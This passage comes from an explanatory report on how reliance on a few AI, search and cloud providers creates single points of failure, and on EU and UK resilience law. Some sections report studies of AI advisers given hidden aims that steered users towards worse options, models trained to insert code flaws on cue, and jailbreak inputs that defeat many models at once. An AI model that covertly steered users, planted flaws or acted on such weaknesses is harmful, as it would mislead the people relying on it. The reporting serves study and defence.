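or 0.6 percentage points. Like the earlier estimate for search rankings, this is probably too high. It assumes that the effect carries over to votes and that everyone it moves had been on the other side, when many users would already support the favoured candidate. An effect this small is also hard to measure precisely with 3,160 people in three groups. On the other hand, the trial covered one policy for eight weeks, and a provider could steer many subjects for years. Nobody has tested whether such small shifts add up or fade.

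### Advice, facts and code

People seldom have a view on which of four unfamiliar fitness trackers to buy, so a chatbot's advice meets less resistance there than on taxes or immigration, where they usually have a view already and may defend it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people choices of this kind, along with emotional problems such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each choice had one good option and three worse ones. Some people consulted a neutral AI adviser, and others consulted one with hidden instructions to promote a worse option.

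Advisers given a hidden aim moved people's preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial choices and 20 in the emotional ones, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which describes the version of the study published in a scientific journal in September 2026. Some of the worse options were products that did not exist. An adviser that also had a list of established manipulation tactics did no more harm than one with only the hidden aim. In the financial choices, 79–87% of people still called the misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. User ratings would therefore have been a poor way to detect the problem, as they were for GPT-4o.

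The trial was small, and people rated imaginary options without spending any money. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) measured actual spending. They surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant mostly recommended cutting back, and the conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their understanding of economics and their ideas about inflation hardly changed, so a survey of their beliefs alone would have missed most of the assistant's influence.

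Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it.

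Later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. But whoever corrupted the provider could delete that instruction. The conspiracy theories were also well known, with plenty of published rebuttals. A user who asks for the dose of a drug or the deadline for an appeal may act on the answer without any persuasion.

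Faulty code depends least on persuasion, because a program runs whatever its author believes. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can learn to insert flaws on cue, but neither persuasion study tested anything like this. Suppose programmers ask an assistant for a million pieces of code that handle passwords, and it puts a subtle flaw in one in every thousand. If reviewers catch 90% of the flaws, 100 remain in use. One of those could be in a package that thousands of other programs install, and repairing the model would not remove it.

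## Would decentralisation reduce the risk?

Decentralisation reduces the risk if a new supplier can keep working, or give a different answer, when something goes wrong at an old one. Proposals for decentralisation range from social networks that run on thousands of small servers to newsrooms that consult several chatbots. Most would limit what one intruder or one company could do. They offer less protection against flaws in the software, data or web pages that all the suppliers use. Users also tend to drift back to a few large providers.

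### Hosting without a single owner

In a federated network, many organisations run their own servers, which exchange messages under common rules. Email works this way, as does Mastodon, a social network with thousands of servers. If a regional newspaper posts there about a factory fire, its server sends a copy to every server where someone follows the newspaper. If the newspaper's server then fails, readers on those other servers can still see the post. No single company can reorder or remove posts for the whole network.

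In peer-to-peer networks, people's computers pass files to one another without fixed servers. One network, IPFS, identifies each file by its cryptographic hash. A reader's program requests a file by its hash, downloads it from any machine that has it, and rejects it if the hash does not match. Readers can therefore get an exact copy of a newspaper article from a stranger's laptop, just as they could from the newspaper's server.

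Checking a file against its hash protects a fixed file, but a news site changes many times a day and every change produces a new hash. Readers have to learn the latest one from somewhere, usually a domain name record or a message signed with the publisher's key. An attacker who controls the record or the key can point everyone to a false article whose hash matches.

Libraries protect archives with a peer-to-peer system called LOCKSS (Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe), which began at Stanford University. Each library collects its own copy of a journal from the publisher. The libraries' machines regularly compare hashes, and a machine whose hash differs from those of a large majority replaces its copy. An intruder would have to alter most of the copies before a comparison revealed the changes. But the machines run similar software, so one flaw could expose many of them. Comparing hashes also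 wouldn't reveal a falsehood that was already in the publisher's version when the libraries collected it, because all the copies would match.

Nottingham uses email to explain how federated systems become concentrated again. Anyone may run a mail server, but fighting spam has made running one so laborious that most organisations pay a specialist to do it. That is why one outage at Microsoft could cut off mailboxes around the world, although email has no central owner. Mastodon has a similar tendency. Since 2023, its apps have suggested that new users join a server run by Mastodon's developers. Many people reach IPFS through gateways, which are ordinary websites that fetch files for them. The reader's browser does not check the file's hash, so a gateway could show an altered file.

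Small servers also share software flaws. In February 2024, Mastodon's developers disclosed one that let attackers impersonate and take over accounts on other servers. A large company can repair such a flaw everywhere at once, but thousands of Mastodon administrators, many of them volunteers, had to install the update themselves. If half of the servers still exposed install a repair every three days, 125 out of 1,000 remain exposed after nine days. AI agents make that delay more dangerous because they can try to attack every exposed server.

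Federation protects best against an outage or an abuse of power at one host, and hashes protect fixed files against tampering on the way to the reader. Neither prevents an attacker with a publisher's stolen password from distributing a false article.

### More search engines

A search engine that rents another company's index, as DuckDuckGo and Yahoo do with Bing's, adds little protection because it still depends on that index. To build an independent index, a company has to copy billions of pages, keep them current and persuade websites to let in an unfamiliar crawler. Many sites allow Google's crawler because they need the visitors Google sends them, but block others. A new engine also lacks Google's records of what people click.

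A rival search engine with its own index and ranking would limit the damage from an attack on Google. If Google's share of search visits fell from 91% to 60%, about a third fewer visits would come from a manipulated ranking, and people who used other engines could notice that Google's results differed.

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission tried to help Google's rivals by issuing an order under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on the largest platforms. Google must start sharing search data with eligible companies in January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The order is legally binding, although this type of proceeding cannot itself lead to a fine.

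According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google has to share what people searched for, which results they saw, in what position, and what they clicked, but not its ranking programs. Providers of chatbots that search the web can apply for the data if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and pass an independent audit. Each recipient can use the data for up to five years to improve its search service, but not to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results systematically.

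Before sharing anything, Google must make the data anonymous. The main steps are:

1. Remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily tell which searches came from the same person.
2. Delete searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, street addresses or account numbers.
3. Blur details and delete further searches until each user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, type of device and language. For 95% of users, the group will have at least 29,000.

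Google had offered data before, but its method removed 90–100% of unique searches, and it excluded chatbots. The trade publication PPC Land reports that this made the data close to useless to the rivals it was meant to help.

Google objects that the new order goes too far the other way. In July its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the order risked weakening privacy and security protections for millions of Europeans, according to SiliconANGLE's *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals* (2026). Google appealed to the EU General Court in Luxembourg in September, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's complaint that it must share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". Google also argues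 that users have not consented, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). It asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

The objection has some force, but the term "search history" is misleading because the data no longer links one person's searches. That link was the main problem in 2006, when the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters identified a woman in Georgia by reading all her searches together. A single search can still identify someone, for instance if it combines an illness with the name of a small village. The remaining risk depends on how reliably Google's software detects such searches and on whether recipients keep to their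 contracts. Each recipient is also one more company from which an intruder could steal the data.

Privacy and resilience conflict most over rare searches. These are the most likely to identify someone, so Google must remove many of them from the data it shares with rivals. But outsiders can also steer answers most easily on obscure subjects, so rivals will get the least help where they need it most. The data will also be at least seven days old, too old to help with searches about same-day news such as a factory fire.

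Rivals could inherit mistakes from Google's click records too. People click on highly ranked results partly because of their rank. If an intruder pushed a false page to the top of Google, the page would collect clicks, and a rival that learned from those clicks might promote it a week or more later. This is conjecture, but if it is right, an engine trained on Google's data would be less independent than one that learned from its own users.

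A US federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its index information and some records of users' behaviour, and to sell them search results for a limited time. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to withhold the data during the appeal. The government filed its own appeal in February. The index information could help a rival build a separate search engine, but bought results only help it get started, and it will repeat Google's errors until it has its own ranking.

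### Do different models make different mistakes?

Asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question is useful only if they can make different mistakes. Overall agreement is a poor test of this, because good models agree mostly because they are right. Researchers therefore count how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%. Random guessing would give a third, because each question had three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

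Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Company names could also be misleading, since a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

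These comparisons overstate how much the models have in common, because wrong options are not equally tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They took the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then estimated how often this would happen anyway, given each model's error rate and how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. Their score is

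κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If two models share a wrong answer in 30% of cases when 20% would be expected, κ is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than expected.

The 38 models in Tieman and Markou's study still shared more errors than expected, but the excess was much smaller for some pairs than for others. The study used a compression program to measure how alike the models' writing was, since two similar texts compress well together. The average excess (κ) was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Choosing models that write differently, rather than choosing by company name, might roughly halve the excess. The correction for expected agreement also removes mistakes that nearly all models make, though these mislead readers just as much.

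A majority vote among models can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting did not always select that answer.

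Results for computer programs are somewhat better. In one experiment in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a vote among three versions of AI-written code cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models helped less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models often failed on the same inputs, especially unusual ones, although some pairs of models overlapped much less.

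Forecasts are another test, because nobody knows the answer when the question is asked. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Between pairs of models, these errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Leaving out questions the models had probably seen answered in training made little difference. Spiro gives 0.1–0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

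That comparison probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would make them both wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The models did share one real bias, overestimating the chance of a yes. Spiro found no clear sign that this bias had spread to people on Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch, but with 179 suitable questions the study could easily have missed a small effect, and the models are old.

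### Better models, more alike

Newer models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that those from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, when they asked seven models how they would trade in 64 invented market situations. After they subtracted the part of each decision that was a correct response to mispricing, the remainder was more strongly correlated between capable models. Two strong models from different companies were more alike than two weak ones from the same company.

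Ross and colleagues also calculated how much it helps to average several models. If σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance for *N* models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second, which was 0.010. One model had a variance of 0.021, so three would reduce the variance to about 0.014, but no number of similar models could bring it below 0.010. Three independent models would have reduced it to 0.007.

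The researchers then built simulated markets in which AI traders traded one asset alongside random traders. With ordinary news, more AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value. In another version, every AI trader received eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, less often than the two weaker models.

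These results are suggestive, but they do not show that changing supplier is useless. Only a handful of the 21 pairs came from the same company, which is too few to rule out an effect. Each market with false comments contained just one AI model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of models would have resisted better. The comments also included an instruction to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether the traders followed instructions.

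### What a second model can catch

All these experiments concern mistakes, not sabotage inside one company. The edit to Grok's instructions in May 2025, for example, left Claude and Gemini unchanged, so a user who asked one of them the same question could have seen that something was wrong. Models that fail the same exam questions can therefore still protect users well against a corrupted provider.

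That protection disappears if the corruption enters through something they share, such as a false web page, a search index, a poisoned archive or another model's answers. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, which is a cheap way to improve it. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also spreads weaknesses. They looked for inputs that made models comply with harmful requests, and counted how many they needed to defeat every model in a group. A low number means the models share weaknesses.

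| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

The figures are averages over many requests, and a better search might have found lower ones. In a separate group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5.3%. A developer who tested each model separately would have missed most of the change.

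Gaps in shared training data have a similar effect. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, proved that models trained on one dataset can share a blind spot that only more independent data will remove. Suppose that one document in 1,000 covers a certain kind of case, and that developers train on a random sample of 1,000 documents. The chance that the sample contains no such document is

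0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Training ten models on that sample instead of one leaves the chance at 37%, because none of them can learn what is missing from it. Doubling the sample lowers the chance to about 14%, and making it five times as large lowers it to 0.7%. Real training sets are much larger, but many draw on Common Crawl, so a subject that its crawler missed may be missing from several companies' models.

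A newsroom that wants a second opinion should use an AI system from a different company that also has a different search index and different training data. The newsroom can check the index more easily than the data, since developers disclose little about their training sets.

### Could one system do the work of many?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the case for variety is overstated. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider employers who all rank job applicants with the same algorithm. They accept that several algorithms usually do better than one of equal quality, because each has different information, but argue that a designer could combine them into a single program. That program could at least reproduce the separate algorithms' decisions, and it could do better by averaging all their estimates for every applicant, whereas an employer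 with its own algorithm uses only one estimate.

Simulations by Hedden and Raghavan support this. The researchers gave each of 1,000 invented applicants a true quality, which each employer saw with random error. The combined system chose the best people on average, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real algorithms' errors are unlikely to be independent, which would reduce the advantage of having several. They add that a combined system may be impractical, because somebody still has to collect all the information the separate algorithms used.

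Their best argument for variety concerns learning. A search engine that never shows a new website collects no evidence about whether people like it. In their model, several groups that learned separately were less likely to overlook the better of two options than one group that pooled its experience. Large platforms reduce this problem by deliberately showing some results they expect to be worse.

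Hedden and Raghavan do not address a single point of attack, and they mention computer security only in a footnote. The closest they come is discussing applicants who try to fool an algorithm. Combining several algorithms' scores does help against this. If a trick adds 10 points to one of ten scores, the average rises by only one point. But an intruder who can edit the program that calculates the average can set it to anything, however varied the ten algorithms are. One faulty update to that program could also stop all ten from being used.

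Users can avoid this by combining answers themselves. A newsroom could send a question to several providers from its own computer and have an editor compare the answers. This costs more than relying on one service. If most newsrooms installed the same free program to do it, an attacker could target that program's publisher instead.

### Models that people can run themselves

An open-weight model gives its users the most independence. Once they have downloaded the file, the developer cannot withdraw it, silently replace it or add hidden instructions. If a cloud or AI provider fails, a newsroom with suitable computers can keep running the model.

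In July 2026, Hugging Face needed independence from hosted models because they refused to process the attack records from an intrusion into its systems. It used an open-weight model instead. Safety filters cannot easily distinguish studying an attack from planning one. A provider could make exceptions for trusted investigators, but the investigators would need its approval at short notice, possibly over a weekend. In the Hugging Face case, the intruding agents turned out to belong to one of the main providers.

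Open weights, however, make misuse harder to prevent. A provider can close a criminal's account, block dangerous requests and add new safeguards overnight, but it can do none of this for a downloaded model. Users can also remove any safeguards built into the weights by training the model further. When OpenAI repeated its test with ChatGPT's ordinary set-up, it found that the instructions and software around a model matter as well, and someone who runs a model privately can leave these protections out.

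Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The lag differs between skills, so it may be longer or shorter for hacking. Either way, defenders have only months to fix the flaws a new closed model can find before anyone can search for them using an open model, with no provider watching. That may not be enough, since the Slammer worm spread widely six months after a patch for the flaw it exploited came out.

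Open weights do not remove concentration either. The largest models need expensive computers, so many people still depend on a hosting company to run them. Many smaller models descend from a few families such as Qwen and Llama, and most developers distribute their open-weight models through Hugging Face. A matching hash shows that a file is the same as everyone else's, but not that it is free of a backdoor. If it has one, so does every copy, and each owner would have to hear about the problem and replace the file themselves. By contrast, OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day.

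The benefits and dangers of open models vary by release. A newsroom that needs a back-up, or an investigator sorting through logs, can often manage with a year-old open model, and nobody can recall models that are already released. The added danger comes mainly from new models with abilities that criminals could not previously get without safeguards. That favours keeping existing open models available and testing each new one for dangerous abilities before release. The hardest cases will be those in which defenders also need the newest abilities because attackers already have them.

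## Can the law require useful redundancy?

Laws in the EU and the UK require financial firms and some of their technology suppliers to prepare for breakdowns, and an EU law gives cloud customers in every industry the right to move elsewhere. These rules help against outages but do much less about altered information, because a company can show that its back-ups start on time without checking whether their contents are still correct.

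### What a law can demand

Legislators can ask for several kinds of redundancy. The table applies them to the regional newspaper that reported the factory fire.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier, ready to take over | One host has an outage, goes bankrupt or refuses service | Both hosts share a flaw, or the second cannot handle the extra traffic |
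| A tested exit plan | A supplier closes, raises its prices or becomes unreliable | Moving takes weeks or months, far too long during an outage |
| Portable data | The newspaper cannot leave because only one company's software can read its archive | Staff still have to learn a new system and rebuild their tools |
| Separate copies | Someone deletes, encrypts or alters the archive | The copies repeat an alteration that nobody noticed in time |
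| A manual fallback | All the newspaper's software fails together | People get through far less work than computers |

A manual fallback is crude, but it is the only item in the table that works without software, so a faulty update cannot disable it. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and broadcasters worldwide. Some airlines in India wrote boarding passes by hand to keep passengers moving.

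### The EU's rules for finance

The most detailed requirements are in the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, it covers financial firms from banks and insurers to crypto-asset companies. Some small firms have lighter duties. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, map which functions depend on which supplier, and look for "potential material single points of failure".

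They must also test their plans for continuing and recovering their work at least once a year. Except at the very smallest firms, these tests must include cyberattack scenarios and a switch from the main systems to the back-ups. Firms also need "sufficiently tested" exit plans for important services they buy from outside. National financial supervisors enforce these duties.

DORA does not generally require a second supplier. Before signing a contract for an important service, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but it may stay with one company. The rule is stricter for central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds. They must have a second site far enough away to have a "distinct risk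 profile".

The act also lets European authorities examine the largest suppliers directly. Three EU financial agencies choose these suppliers using the firms' registers and consider how much damage a failure would do and how easily customers could switch, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that the first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and OpenAI were not on it.

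One of the three agencies leads oversight of each listed company, and can inspect the company and recommend changes. If the company withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the agency can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. It cannot fine a company merely for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the company's services. This threat is weakest against the most important suppliers, because cutting banks off from a cloud they cannot easily replace would cause the kind of disruption the act is supposed to prevent.

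### The British regime

In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those companies more directly. HM Treasury (2024) says this conclusion led to the UK's regime for "critical third parties", which Parliament created in 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then write and enforce the rules for them.

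The regime's rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a company only after the Treasury has designated it, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. They applied to no company until 13 July 2026, when they began to cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, named in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). These companies must regularly test whether they could keep disruption to their most important services for the financial sector at a tolerable level in severe but plausible scenarios. The regulators' 2024 policy statements, cited in Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026), give the details.

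Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). Google and Microsoft provide both services, but the first group included no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026), Linklaters expects the Treasury to add companies on a rolling basis.

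Google's power failure in London came three months after the company's designation, which is too soon to judge the regime. It does show how narrow the regime is, because the outage disrupted courts and hospitals as well as banks, and the regulators' powers cover only services to finance.

### The right to leave a cloud

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) is broader, because it protects cloud customers in the EU whatever their business. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025:

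- A cloud provider cannot demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave.
- It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds.
- The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve data.
- Until 12 January 2027 the provider may charge no more than the move costs it. After that it may charge nothing.

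Providers of basic computing and storage must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Other providers must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common machine-readable format. National authorities enforce these rules, and each EU country sets its own penalties.

The Data Act makes it cheaper to leave a cloud provider, but it does less for a customer who wants to use two providers at once. Even after January 2027, a provider may charge that customer the cost of transferring data between the two clouds. Using two at once matters more for redundancy, because a newspaper cannot complete a 30-day move during a 14-hour outage. The act also does not require anyone to rehearse a move.

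Competition authorities have begun examining why so few customers switch cloud provider. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. An inquiry group recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether those two companies' clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, the law it used to order Google to share search data. The Commission aimed to finish in about a year.

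The EU is also using its own budget to support alternatives. In April 2026 it awarded groups including Luxembourg's Post Telecom and Germany's StackIT a contract for European-controlled cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, according to IÉSEG's *Cloud tech outages*. That is at most €30 million a year, while customers worldwide spend $168 billion on cloud services in one quarter. The contract may keep a few European suppliers in business, but it will not change the market much.

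### What the United States has instead

The United States has no general equivalent of DORA or the Data Act. Under the Bank Service Company Act, federal banking regulators can examine companies that perform services for banks, but this doesn't protect newspapers or hospitals. IDM's *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet* reports that federal guidance encourages organisations to list the clouds they depend on and to rely less on any single one. Organisations can mostly ignore this advice if following it costs too much.

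The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, asked for comments on the cloud market in 2023. After the AWS outage of October 2025, public interest groups sent a letter urging it to investigate and complaining that many organisations rely on a single provider, according to CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder*. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), from Vanderbilt University, goes further and proposes a federal law that would separate some of the cloud companies' businesses, make data portable and treat large clouds as critical infrastructure.

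### Few duties to compare copies

DORA contains some protection against altered information. Firms must guard data against corruption, and when they restore their own back-ups they must use systems separate from the ones that failed. After an incident, they must check the recovered data, including whether it is consistent with records held by other organisations. Companies that report trades to the authorities must have systems that look for omissions and obvious errors.

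Checks on recovered data begin only after somebody has noticed an incident. Finance can rely on incidents being noticed more than other industries can, because a payment normally leaves records at two banks, and a false entry at one will soon cause a dispute. A news article or a page of drug doses usually has no second record that anyone compares it with.

Outside finance, the EU's NIS2 directive sets security requirements for health, energy, transport and digital infrastructure, including cloud services and content delivery networks, and for search engines. Companies must manage back-ups and plan for recovery. The directive does not require a delivery network to compare the pages it serves with an independent copy, or a search engine to let outsiders compare its index with one. A company could therefore comply with most of these laws and still distribute a false page without interruption.

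### How LOCKSS copies vote

LOCKSS, the libraries' system for preserving journals, combines independent copies with regular comparison. Its worldwide network now has 80 libraries, 13,200 journals and serials, and 23,600 books, according to LOCKSS. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, designed the voting and tested it in simulations. It works like this:

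1. About every three months, a library's machine picks a random sample of other machines that hold the same material, typically one year of a journal. In the simulations it invited 20 and needed at least 10 votes.
2. It sends each voter a fresh random number. The voter combines this with its own copy and returns a hash of the result, as *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* explains. Because the number is new each time, a voter cannot simply send an old hash again.
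3. If no more than three votes disagree with the library's copy, the machine keeps it.
4. If no more than three votes agree, the machine treats its copy as damaged. It fetches another from a voter that disagreed, and counts again.
5. If the result lies anywhere in between, the machine raises an alarm, and librarians have to find out what happened.

Once all 20 votes are in, the machine keeps its copy if at least 17 agree with it, replaces it if 3 or fewer do, and raises an alarm if 4 to 16 do. An ordinary majority vote would settle an 11 to 9 split automatically. LOCKSS treats such a close result as a warning, because disks fail one at a time and random damage would rarely affect nine copies at once.

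False alarms are rare enough for people to take the real ones seriously. In simulations where each copy suffered unnoticed damage every five years on average, a typical library had a false alarm about once every 120 years. Damage was much rarer on the real machines. In more than 200 machine-years of testing, only one machine had errors that affected a vote.

### What an attacker would have to control

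To replace a good copy without an alarm, an attacker needs at least 17 of the 20 votes. If the attacker controls a share *p* of the machines and the sample is random, the chance of this is

Σ C(20, *m*) × *p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *m*), for *m* = 17 to 20,

where C(20, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* machines from 20. With a third of the machines, the chance is about 1 in 350,000. With half, it is about 1 in 780, and with four-fifths it is 41%.

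Low turnout helps an attacker. If only ten machines vote, an attacker needs seven of them, and someone who controls a third of the network gets that many about 2% of the time. An attacker might therefore try to keep honest machines too busy to vote. LOCKSS makes this harder by requiring whoever calls a vote to do a large calculation for each machine they invite.

The samples are also not perfectly random, because each machine chooses from a list of others it has met. Captured machines can gradually fill these lists by recommending one another. In the simulations, attackers who started with 20% of the machines and behaved well for years could fill 40–55% of the average list. To slow this down, a newly recommended machine must first cast a correct vote that does not count, and each library regularly adds machines run by institutions it knows.

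Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 machines and an attacker with unlimited computing power who waited up to 20 years and then attacked for up to 10. They counted damage as irrecoverable once more than half of all copies were bad. With the strongest setting for adding known machines, an attacker who began with 34% of the network never caused irrecoverable damage. An attacker who began with 35% to 40%, the highest share they tested, caused it in at most 12% of runs.

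A takeover of 34% can still do harm, because readers at the captured libraries could receive false copies immediately. The voting kept the damage from spreading much further. That further spread raised the average reader's risk of a bad copy by only 2.7 percentage points beyond what the takeover itself had caused.

Real networks are also smaller. In a network of 80 libraries, a third is 27 machines, and fewer libraries may hold a given journal. The simulated design assumed that libraries would use several independently written versions of the software, but in practice they install LOCKSS's own version and so share its flaws. A law that copied the LOCKSS model would therefore have to require different software as well as different owners.

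The system suits material that should never change, such as old journals, court judgments, published laws and released versions of a program. It is deliberately slow so that an attacker cannot change many copies quickly, which makes it unsuitable for a live news page. A newspaper could add each day's final edition to such an archive, though. Libraries generally need the publisher's permission to keep copies, so legislators could start by giving libraries a clear right to collect and compare copies of public records.

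### What redundancy costs

LOCKSS is cheap because it uses ordinary computers and can wait hours for a result. In 2003 Maniatis and colleagues estimated that the hardware to keep one year of the largest journal they found cost less than $5. A second cloud that can take over a busy website within minutes costs far more because it needs spare capacity and staff who know both systems.

Many companies reasonably decide not to pay for redundancy. Suppose a one-day outage happens every four years and costs a newspaper £20,000, an average of £5,000 a year. A standby host that would prevent it costs £12,000 a year, so the newspaper saves money by going without. But if each outage also costs readers and local businesses £40,000, the total loss averages £15,000 a year, and the standby is worth having. This is the main economic argument for a legal requirement. It also suggests that the public should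 pay part of the cost of the standby, because a small publisher might otherwise cut reporting to afford it.

A second supplier also gives attackers another way in. Suppose each host has a 1% chance per year of a break-in that lets someone alter the newspaper's pages. With two independent hosts, the chance of at least one such break-in is

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199,

or about 2%. The spare has made an outage less dangerous and tampering nearly twice as likely. If the newspaper compares the two sites and investigates every difference, however, an attacker has to alter both in the same way to stay hidden. The chance that both hosts suffer a break-in in the same year is only 0.01², or 0.01%. A law that required the second copy without the comparison could leave readers more exposed to false pages than before.

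Even comparing the two sites fails if both take their articles from the same content management system, because one stolen password can then alter the articles on both. A newspaper that backs up its archive every night and keeps each copy for 30 days can undo an alteration only if someone notices it within that time. Attacks can last longer than that, and the one that hijacked Notepad++ updates went on for about six months. Text costs little to store, so the newspaper could also keep one copy from each month for several years, but it would still have to work out which copy was the last unaltered one.

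It is harder to stop firms from complying only on paper. DORA requires firms to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business, but a bank is unlikely to move its core systems out of AWS just to prove that it can. It will more likely test a small part of the move or run a tabletop exercise. A supervisor could get better evidence by choosing one service at short notice and asking the bank to run it from the back-up for a day. To test integrity, the supervisor could secretly alter a harmless record in a test copy and see how long the bank takes to find it. Such tests carry some risk, but they would uncover problems that a review of a written plan can miss.

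### Break up the large providers or supervise them?

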